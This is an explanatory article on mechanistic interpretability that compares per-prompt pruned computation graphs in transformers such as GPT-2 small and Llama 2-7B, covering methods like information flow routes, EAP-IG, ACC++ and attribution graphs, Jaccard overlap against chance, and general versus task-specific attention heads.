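# Prompt-specific and task-general routes in pruned transformer graphs

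## What is a pruned graph, and what counts as two prompts sharing one?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, that determines how probable that token is to come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain these outputs by the computation inside the network. It usually explains a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for it. Researchers have mostly looked for one circuit per behaviour, using hundreds or thousands of prompts together. They can also draw a graph of the computation for each prompt separately, prune it to its most important parts and compare the results. How much two pruned graphs agree depends partly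 on the model and partly on how researchers draw, prune and compare them.

### From the residual stream to a graph

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back into it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer amount to independent units whose outputs are summed. The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Heads and MLPs are both commonly called components.

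Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, a model of about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. It computes its logits from a vector that is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of these 144 heads and 12 MLPs. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) searched for the components behind a numerical task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, they tested all 156 outputs one at a time to be sure they considered every component that acts directly on the model's output.

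Because the stream is a sum, the computation is also a graph, with the components as its nodes. The input to a late component contains the output of each earlier component as a separate term, so one can draw an edge for each term and ask what would happen if that term alone were different. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is so high because each attention head has three inputs, the query, the key and the value, and each counts as a separate destination. The query and key set how much attention the head pays to each position, and the value supplies the content that it moves. A route is a chain of edges from an input token to the output. GPT-2 small has 13<sup>12</sup> routes, or about 23 trillion, even counting only those that pass through attention heads alone, with at most one head per layer. A drawing of that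 many routes would be unreadable, and most edges contribute very little to any one prediction.

Researchers define the graph differently. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) used the token representations at each layer and position as nodes, and the heads and MLPs as the edges between them. Others use single neurons as nodes, which multiplies the number of nodes several hundredfold. Node counts from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

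### Three tasks, and how to score a part

Three tasks are common because small models do them well and changing one word of the prompt is enough to remove the behaviour. Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt.

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected continuation | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | A third name, such as "Sally", replaces the second "John" |
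| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number from 33 to 99 | "1701" replaces "1732" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "key" replaces "keys" |

Each task needs a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For greater-than it is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. Subject-verb agreement uses a similar measure for verbs.

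Activation patching uses the pair of prompts to test one part of the model. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt with a single stored activation swapped in. If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply when one head's output comes from the "Sally" prompt, that head was carrying information that depends on the repeated "John". This takes one run per part, so testing every edge of GPT-2 small on one prompt takes 32,491 runs. Attribution takes less compute because it estimates all the contributions together from activations or gradients, with no separate intervention for each part.

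Patching is one kind of ablation, which means removing what a part contributes. The simplest kind sets the part's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who introduced the IOI task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results. They suspected that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a sort of constant, so they replaced each output with its average over other prompts.

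Once every part has a score, researchers commonly prune the graph either by setting a threshold or by keeping a fixed share of the parts. Ferrando and Voita use a threshold, working backwards from the final vector and keeping only the edges whose importance exceeds a chosen value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, keep the top K per cent of nodes for each prompt, with K from 1 to 30.

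The choice of pruning rule affects any later comparison. With a threshold, the size of the graph varies. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a tracing method that stops at a threshold, and its graphs of GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges for IOI, but 45 nodes and 81 edges for greater-than. Keeping the top K per cent makes all graphs the same size, whether or not the predictions depend on equally many parts. The graph for an easy prompt then includes parts that hardly matter, and these may well differ from prompt to prompt for no interesting reason.

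A pruned graph is only worth studying if it still does the job. Faithfulness measures this. Write *G* for the full model, *C* for the circuit with everything outside it ablated, ∅ for the model with everything ablated, and *m* for the measure of behaviour. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 in the circuit. The faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted this form in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because it gives 0 and 1 clear meanings. A circuit that scores 0 recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and one that scores 1 matches the full model on the measure. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push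 against the correct name, and a circuit that omits such heads can score above 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents significant changes in scores from small, reasonable-seeming changes to the ablation method.

### Four meanings of "the same circuit"

The claim that two prompts use the same circuit means, at its weakest, that their graphs contain the same heads (or the same components, if MLPs count). Li and Subramani compare circuits this way, as sets of nodes.

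Sharing edges is a stricter condition than sharing heads. Suppose head A feeds head B and B feeds head C on one prompt, while A and B each feed C directly on another. The two graphs contain the same three heads, but of the three distinct edges across them, only the edge from B to C appears in both.

Even the same edge can carry different signals on different prompts. A head's attention usually depends on a few directions in the residual stream, and the signal it receives from an earlier component is what that component writes along those directions. In the IOI circuit, one group of heads steers a later group away from the repeated name, "John". Wang and colleagues found that the first group does this with two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first stood, and that the position signal has the larger effect. So one prompt could depend mainly on the name and another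 mainly on the position, and both graphs would show the same heads and edges. Franco and colleagues found similar variation, with IOI prompts falling into clusters in which heads receive systematically different signals. When they ran IOI in four languages, the components were largely common to all four, but the signals were often specific to one language.

Under the fourth meaning, two prompts share a circuit if the same function gets done, whichever parts do it. Wang and colleagues ablated all the "name mover" heads, which copy the remaining name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The circuit is the same by function, even though different heads carry it out. Function is also all that one can compare between models, because the sixth head of layer 9 in one model has no particular relation to the sixth head of layer 9 in another.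 In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer, meaning that copying their activations from a second prompt makes the model give the second prompt's answer. They tried every subset of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture. When they required this to work more than 95% of the time, models that differed only in their random training seed needed two heads in some cases and three in others, although all of them get at least 98.9% of IOI prompts right.

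The same two prompts can share a graph under one of these readings but not under another. A finding that "the circuit changes with the wording" may be true of signals but false of heads, so most of the apparent disagreements in this literature first need to be checked for a difference in reading.

### Measuring overlap against chance

The usual measure of agreement between two graphs' heads or edges is the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the graphs share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The index is lower than one might expect. For example, two graphs of 100 nodes each that share 57 nodes score about 0.4.

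Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on how much of the model each graph keeps. Say the model has *N* parts and each graph keeps a fraction *p* of them at random. They share about *p*²*N* parts and together cover about 2*pN* − *p*²*N*, so the index to expect by chance is

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

That gives a chance overlap of 0.005 for graphs that keep 1% of the parts, 0.05 for 10%, 0.18 for 30% and 0.33 for 50%. An overlap of 0.4 is about eighty times chance at 1% and barely above chance at 50%.

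Two graphs of different sizes cannot have an overlap score of 1, so a 45-node graph that lies wholly inside an 85-node graph scores only 0.53. Real graphs also draw unevenly on different types of component. Li and Subramani found that in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. If a model has 672 heads and 28 MLPs, and each graph consists of all 28 MLPs plus 42 random heads, then each graph keeps 10% of the model. The formula predicts an overlap of 0.05 for such graphs, but their expected overlap is about 0.28. Nearly all of this overlap comes from the MLPs, and it would be there even if the heads had nothing to do with the task.

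Li and Subramani's results show why comparing overlap with chance is only a start. With graphs cut to the top 10% of components, the circuits that one attribution method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Both numbers are several times the simple chance level, and a reader who saw only the 0.56 figure might take it as evidence of a shared task mechanism.

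High overlap does not guarantee faithfulness either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues compared two fast attribution methods whose circuits both shared most of their nodes with reference circuits from slower causal tests. One method's circuits were still less faithful than the other's on many tasks. A graph can contain nearly all the right parts but still lack an edge that the behaviour depends on.

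### One mechanism per task

Most circuit studies average over prompts rather than comparing them, a practice that follows Wang and colleagues' work on IOI. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how much each head affected the average logit difference. They found a single circuit for all 15 templates, made up of 26 heads in seven classes, and explained it as a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. With everything else ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference. They allowed for variation between prompts only in their ablations, where they computed averages within each template because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

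Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging the scores assumes every prompt is an instance of the same computation, and that the procedure returns one circuit even if this is wrong. Suppose half the prompts for a task depend entirely on head A and the other half entirely on head B. Each head then has an average score of one half, pruning keeps both, and the resulting circuit is faithful on every prompt although no prompt uses both heads. The averages would be the same if every prompt used A and B equally, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at individual prompts.

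## How is a graph extracted for a single prompt?

Methods for extracting a single prompt's graph differ mainly in how they score parts of the model. A head may score highly because its output makes up a large share of the residual stream, because changing that output would change the answer, or because a later head's attention depends on it. The scoring method affects any comparison between prompts, since a part can recur across graphs only if the method scores it as important.

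### Information flow routes

The per-prediction approach began with Ferrando and Voita, whose method needs a single forward pass, meaning one ordinary run of the model. It works from the top of the network downwards:

1. Start with the final residual stream vector, from which the model computes its logits.
2. Write this vector as the sum of the vectors that flow into it, one for each incoming edge.
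3. Compute the importance of each edge and keep those above a threshold τ.
4. Do the same for every lower vector that a kept edge leads to, until none remain.

An edge is important if its vector, taken alone, is already close to the sum. For a sum *y* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>,

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\right)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

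where ‖·‖<sub>1</sub> adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose *y* = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The length of *y* is 6, and the three vectors lie at distances 2, 5 and 5 from it, so the proximities are 4, 1 and 1. The importances are then 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and a threshold of 0.2 keeps only the first edge. A vector such as (−1, 0), which points away from the sum, would lie at distance 7. Its proximity would be zero, and no threshold would keep it.

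At an MLP there are two incoming edges, the MLP's output and the residual stream before the MLP. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Ferrando and Voita split it into one vector per head and source token. They treat the attention weights as constants, which means the graph shows what a head moved and from where, but not why it attended there. Because attention output is split into many vectors and MLP output is not, MLPs generally have higher importance than heads, and a single threshold for both favours MLPs.

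Importance in this sense is also local, because the formula measures an edge's contribution to the vector it flows into, not to the prediction. If an edge supplies 5% of a vector, and that vector supplies 5% of the next one, a threshold of 0.04 keeps both edges, although the first supplies only about 0.25% of the second vector. A large head output can also count as important even if it raises "Mary" and "John" equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

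The main advantages are speed and generality. On 50 IOI examples, the method took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that relies on patching. It also works on any text, without a template or corrupted prompt. Because it makes no interventions, other heads cannot distort the result by compensating for an ablated head. But without interventions, the method also doesn't test whether the model's output depends on the parts shown in the graph.

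### EAP-IG on one example

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates what patching would do to the answer. Hanna and colleagues developed it to find task circuits, with scores averaged over many prompts, but the score is defined for a single pair of clean and corrupted prompts. For an edge from component *u* to component *v* it is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

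The first factor is the difference between *u*'s output on the corrupted prompt and on the clean one. The second is the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the input of *v*, where *L* is the measure of the behaviour with its sign reversed. This gradient measures how sensitive the behaviour is to a small change in that input. The method averages it over *m* mixtures of the two prompts' token embeddings, *z* and *z*′, in different proportions.

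The averaging corrects a fault in the earlier version, which used only the gradient on the clean prompt. Suppose the measured behaviour equals some activation up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 above that. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would take the behaviour from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the earlier version scores the edge at zero. If the activation moves evenly between the two prompts, its values on five blends are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More blends would bring the estimate closer to the true value of 1, but Hanna and colleagues found that five were enough in practice.

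They then rank edges by absolute score, which also keeps the parts that push against the right answer.

Li and Subramani apply the method to one example at a time, with 1,000 examples per task, and keep the top K per cent of nodes. At K = 10, that is about 23 of the 234 components in Google's Gemma 2 2B and about 119 of the 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The graph keeps the edges between the selected nodes. Two prompts with the same nodes therefore have the same edges, so this version cannot detect a change in how the same heads are connected.

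Li and Subramani also ran relevance patching (RelP), a close relative of EAP-IG. It uses the same activation difference but replaces the gradient with a signal that passes backwards through the network under rules that keep its total the same from layer to layer. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, yet their component scores on the same example had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Because the methods agree so weakly on a single prompt, comparisons between prompts are only meaningful if the same method produced all the graphs.

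### ACC++: why a head attends where it does

Information flow routes take attention weights as given. Franco and colleagues built ACC++ to explain those weights. Both methods need one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, but in ACC++ a part counts as important only if some head's attention depends on it.

Take a head at token *d* that attends to an earlier token *s*. Before normalisation, the attention score is a product of the two residual stream vectors with the head's query-key matrix Ω, which combines the weights for its queries and keys. Singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with a strength σ<sub>k</sub> and a pair of directions *u*<sub>k</sub> and *v*<sub>k</sub>:

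$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each pair of directions acts as a channel. The score rises when the attending token has content along *u*<sub>k</sub> and the attended token has matching content along *v*<sub>k</sub>. Each token's vector is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so one can calculate how much each component contributed to each channel. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small receives input from 118 earlier components (108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding) and has 64 channels, which gives about 7,500 candidates for each of the two tokens.

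ACC++ ranks the candidates by their contribution to the final attention weight, again with integrated gradients. If candidate *i* adds *C*<sub>ij</sub> to the score of token *j*, and *p*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) is the attention on token *j* when all scores are scaled by *t*, then the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\left(C_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,C_{ij}\right)dt$$

The bracket compares what the signal adds to token *s*'s score with what it adds to the tokens' scores on average. It is zero for a signal that raises every token's score by the same amount, as it should be, because such a signal leaves the attention weights unchanged.

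ACC++ then removes candidate signals in order of rank, recomputing the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold of *k*/*d*. Here *d* is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and *k* is 2.5 for IOI. With 15 tokens, evenly spread attention would be 0.07 per token and the threshold is 0.17. If removing the top three signals one by one lowers a weight from 0.70 to 0.50, 0.25 and then 0.12, those three become edges in the graph. ACC++ does this once for the attending token and once for the attended tokens.

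To build the graph, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the logit of the answer. For each attention head among them, they identify the upstream components whose signals explain where it attends, then repeat this for the heads that sent those signals, and so on. The chain stops at an MLP because ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP's output. The graph's edges also explain only where heads attend, not the content they copy.

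Patching parts one at a time can miss two signals if either is enough to keep a head's attention weight high, because removing only one changes little. ACC++ removes signals cumulatively until the weight falls below the threshold, so it will normally pick up both. But because it stops there, it leaves out any weaker signal further down the ranking, even one that contributed.

The size of the graph depends heavily on such details. An earlier version, ACC, chose components and channels separately and ranked them with a linear approximation of attention. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, its graphs averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges, while those from ACC++ average 87 and 215 and still meet the test of bringing the attention weight below the threshold. To check that the signals matter for the answer as well as for attention, Franco and colleagues ablated some of them. IOI performance changed substantially,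 while ablating random signals had much weaker effects.

### Attribution graphs over learned features

Heads and MLPs are large units that can do many unrelated jobs, so a shared MLP is weak evidence of shared computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller units called features. A feature is a unit in a separately trained network, ideally active only when one recognisable thing is present, such as the word "digital". The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

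A separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which around a hundred are active at each token position.

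Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. Errors build up from layer to layer, and on a varied set of prompts the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the imitation error at every layer and position as a fixed term, and holds attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly.

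With those parts fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activation of *s* and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> is the total strength of the direct connections between the two. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its input. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate outputs.

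The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix *A*, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, feature A might supply 0.5 of feature B's input and 0.1 of the output node's input, while B supplies 0.4 of the output node's input. A's influence on the output is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The procedure keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the influence remaining in the pruned graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Unlike the local importance used in information flow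 routes, this score tracks a contribution all the way to the output, so a long chain of weak links adds little.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the corresponding letter. "National" has hardly any influence. The authors suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention, which their method holds fixed and cannot show. ACC++ traces that part of the computation, so graphs from the two methods could differ completely on one prompt without contradicting each other.

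The local replacement model may work differently from the original even when their outputs match exactly. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on other features. The influence shown in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, which suggests that the graphs are a fairly good guide to the original model, though some of their links may be wrong.

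Features also make recurrence harder to define. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital", each tuned to different cases and contexts of the word. All three do the same job here, and the authors group them by hand into one unit. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried could handle every situation they needed. Another prompt might activate only one of the three features. The two graphs would then differ when compared feature by feature, even though the step in the computation is the same.

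### Query circuits

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) return to the model's own heads and MLPs and set a stricter goal. For any question and any given number of edges, they aim to find a circuit of that size that reproduces the model's behaviour on that one question. Their tests include ordinary exam questions from the MMLU and ARC Challenge benchmarks, as well as IOI and arithmetic.

The usual faithfulness formula is unsuitable for a single prompt because it divides by the gap between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted versions, which can be tiny or negative. The score here is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question from MMLU, the model scored −0.04 on the clean version and −0.16 on the corrupted one, so a circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of about 2.2. On another question, the model scored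 higher on the corrupted version, which made the gap negative.

Wu and Barez therefore measure how far the circuit is from the full model, in either direction. In the notation used earlier for faithfulness, their normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(G) - m(C)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where *m*(∅) is the full model's score on the corrupted question. NDF is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly, and 0 if it misses by at least the gap between the two versions of the question. The circuit in the first example misses by 0.14 when the gap is 0.12, so its NDF is 0.

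By this measure, plain EAP-IG did badly on single questions. On MMLU's astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 386,713 edges to do better than a random selection. Averaging the gradient over more blends did not help. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the fact that the method scores each edge separately, although edges act in combination. Averaging scores over a whole dataset reduces the problem because the other prompts dilute a score that is high by accident on one prompt.

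Their solution, best-of-N sampling, uses paraphrases because a paraphrase's scores sometimes give a faithful circuit for the original question when the question's own scores do not. They generate nine paraphrases, compute edge scores separately for the question and each paraphrase, build a circuit from each set of scores, and test all ten circuits on the original question. The most faithful one becomes the query circuit. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, these circuits reached an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of scores gave no improvement over the question's own scores, so the gain comes from choosing between circuits.

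This result shows that small circuits can roughly reproduce the model's answer to a single question. It is weaker evidence that the model uses those edges, because the procedure selects the circuit by the same measure used to report the result. Wu and Barez tested whether the sampling merely finds lucky combinations. For one IOI prompt, they compared the circuits from the prompt and its paraphrases with a circuit for the whole task, each with a budget of 500 edges. All the circuits shared 66 edges, while two random sets of 500 would share about eight. The circuits therefore have a common core, but it makes up only 13% of each. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the prompt's own scores.

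They also tested whether circuits with a higher NDF are more useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favours "he" or "she", they switched off gender-related features found in the best and the worst of ten circuits. The gap between the two pronouns' probabilities, initially 0.54, shrank by 0.063 when the features came from the best circuits and by 0.011 when they came from the worst. The difference is statistically clear, but most of the bias remained even with the best circuits.

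Best-of-N sampling complicates comparisons between prompts. The circuit for a prompt may come entirely from another version's scores, and in the IOI experiments the "paraphrases" were nine other prompts chosen at random from the dataset. Two nearly identical prompts can therefore have quite different circuits just because the method selected a different candidate for each.

### Total and contrastive importance

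Information flow routes, ACC++ and attribution graphs use no corrupted prompt. They measure total importance, so any part that contributed enough to the computation can enter the graph. EAP-IG and query circuits measure contrastive importance, which depends on what changes between two prompts.

In the first worked example, suppose the corrupted prompt leaves the vector (3, 1) unchanged and turns (1, 0) into (0, 0). Information flow routes still give (3, 1) an importance of 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies by the change in activation, which is zero for (3, 1). That vector therefore scores zero however much the model depends on it, and only (1, 0) can have a nonzero score.

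In a real prompt, this contrast removes a lot. Attention only looks backwards, so everything the model computes before the first altered word is identical in both runs. In the IOI example, where "Sally" replaces the second "John", this includes all the processing of "When Mary and John went to the store". A head that does essential work only on those words will be absent from the contrastive graph. Heads that do the same general work on both prompts also tend to drop out, and Ferrando and Voita did find heads that appear on nearly every IOI route but not in the circuit found by patching.

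Total graphs tend to overlap more across prompts and tasks because they include the components needed for all text. The overlap between contrastive graphs depends partly on whether the researcher altered the same kind of word in each prompt. A researcher can derive a contrast from total importance by extracting graphs for both prompts and subtracting one from the other, as Ferrando and Voita do with head frequencies. Total importance can't be recovered from a contrast, because a head gets a contrastive score of zero whether it did nothing on either prompt or did the same indispensable thing on both.

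## Which attention heads appear on nearly every route, and which only on some?

The simplest way to compare many per-prompt graphs is to count how often each attention head appears in them. A head's activation frequency is the share of prompts whose graph includes it. Ferrando and Voita published these counts in 2024 for two older models, GPT-2 small and Meta's Llama 2-7B. Some heads appeared in the graphs for nearly every prompt, and others only for certain kinds of text. Work on newer models has mostly used other measures, such as attention weights or the damage from removing a head, which do not always pick out the same heads.

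### Heads on every IOI route

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes in GPT-2 small for IOI prompts and for contrasting prompts with three different names. The heads in the IOI routes were largely those that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but several heads outside the patching circuit also had an activation frequency near 1, meaning that they appeared in nearly every route. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted each head's frequency on the contrasting prompts from its frequency on the IOI prompts. For example, a head that appears in 98% of the IOI routes and 97% of the contrasting routes would score 0.01, while one that appears in 90% and 10% would score 0.8.

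Both results are right because the routes measure total importance, while patching measures contrastive importance. The general heads contribute to the prediction of "Mary", but they contribute about as often when no name is repeated, so they don't explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John".

Comparing how often heads appear on the two types of prompt can also miss heads that patching finds. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes some previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, but Ferrando and Voita found such heads important on both types of prompt. *APP* (2025), a paper on faster circuit search, shows a previous-token head with the same attention pattern on clean and corrupted IOI prompts, although the words differ. Frequency measures only whether such a head was active, whereas patching also detects the change in what it copies when the names change.

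### General heads that are not always on

Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text to look for general heads outside any one task. They counted how often each head affected the residual stream at a token position, rather than how often it appeared for a prompt. Heads were active most often in the lower layers and less often in higher ones.

Previous-token heads again stood out. Ferrando and Voita define these as heads that, in at least 70% of cases, put more than half of their influence on the previous token. They measure influence by the importance of the vectors a head moves, not by its attention weights. Llama 2-7B has several such heads, and almost all were by far the most important heads in their layers.

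They are general partly because they take part in copying. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses the marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of small open models. They varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data. Between 85% and 100% of this two-step mechanism recurred in all five conditions.

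The label "previous-token head" describes a head's main function, but few heads have only one. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, classified where all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B attended over 102,400 token positions from four novels. The previous token was the most common of Oskin's target categories for 214 heads. But the median head gave its most common target only 23% of the attention counted, and just one head came close to having a single function. These shares are based on attention weights, so they can't be compared directly with Ferrando and Voita's 50% criterion.

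The other general type that Ferrando and Voita identified is the subword-merging head. Language models split many words into several tokens, so "interpretability" might become "interpret" and "ability". A subword-merging head collects information from the earlier pieces of a word at the later ones. The definition has two conditions:

- In at least 70% of cases, a later piece gets more than half of its influence within the head from earlier pieces of the same word.
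- In at least 70% of cases, the head's total influence on the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005%.

The heads that act on the later pieces of split words are in the lower layers and are among the most important heads there, but by definition they do almost nothing at the start of a word. They are general because split words occur in every kind of text, but they are not always active. If a fifth of all tokens were later pieces of words, a head active on exactly those tokens would have a frequency of 0.2 per token, although it would appear somewhere in almost any paragraph. A low frequency therefore doesn't show that a head specialises in a subject or task. Two prompts for the same task can also have different graphs simply because one contains a rare surname that is split into pieces.

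### Heads for particular kinds of text

Ferrando and Voita then compared the average importance of heads in Llama 2-7B across web text, computer code, several languages, and addition and subtraction problems, using 1,000 sentences from each domain. The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text. The important heads for code and for non-English text differed from both sets. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but several heads were active for only one of the two. The researchers found heads for non-English text in general but none for a single language. They suspect this is because the training data contained too little of each language.

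The importance of MLPs also varied, falling to zero in some layers on addition and subtraction, so some routes leave out whole MLPs.

The weights of some specialised heads are consistent with this. Ferrando and Voita used the weights alone to calculate which words a head's output makes more likely, so the results don't depend on the sentences used to find the heads. One code head promotes "return" and its variants, and another promotes terms such as "iOS", "Xcode" and "Java". The heads for non-English text promote words in several languages.

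Neither result shows that the model needs these heads, but ablations in newer models provide better evidence. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed random subsets of heads in six Llama and Qwen models and used regression to estimate each head's effect on a task. Zeroing the top five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 41 percentage points, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. Two of the maths heads accounted for 35 points of the drop. Earlier work on arithmetic had found that one attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

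The separation is partly a result of the procedure, because Bair and colleagues first filtered out heads that damaged many tasks at once. The remaining task-specific heads are also not enough to do the task, since performance was poor when the researchers kept them and removed most of the others.

One behaviour can involve both general and specific heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, models' tendency to reuse what already appeared in the prompt. Searches with different types of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core group of heads that transferred from one type to another.

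The active components also depend on the current token's part of speech. Ferrando and Voita recorded the importance of every head and MLP for each token, then plotted tokens with similar importance values close together. Function words, such as prepositions and determiners, formed clusters by part of speech. Nouns and other content words mostly fell into one large cluster, probably because their processing depends more on context. The patterns followed the current token more closely than the next one. A graph for a prediction therefore partly reflects the kind of word at the end of the prompt, whatever the task.

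### Attention sinks

In one outlying cluster in the plot, 823 of the 826 points were the first full stop in a text. At these tokens, nearly all heads and MLPs had almost no importance outside the first and last few layers, so the residual stream passed through most of the network unchanged. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Later tokens attended to this full stop as they did to the special marker that the model places at the beginning of every text. Both are attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning.

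Sinks exist because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move at some position still has to attend to something. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how a sink with a near-zero value vector effectively switches the head off at that position. If a head puts a weight of 0.98 on a sink whose value vector has length 0.01, and the other 0.02 on tokens with values of length 1, the weighted sum has a length of at most about 0.03.

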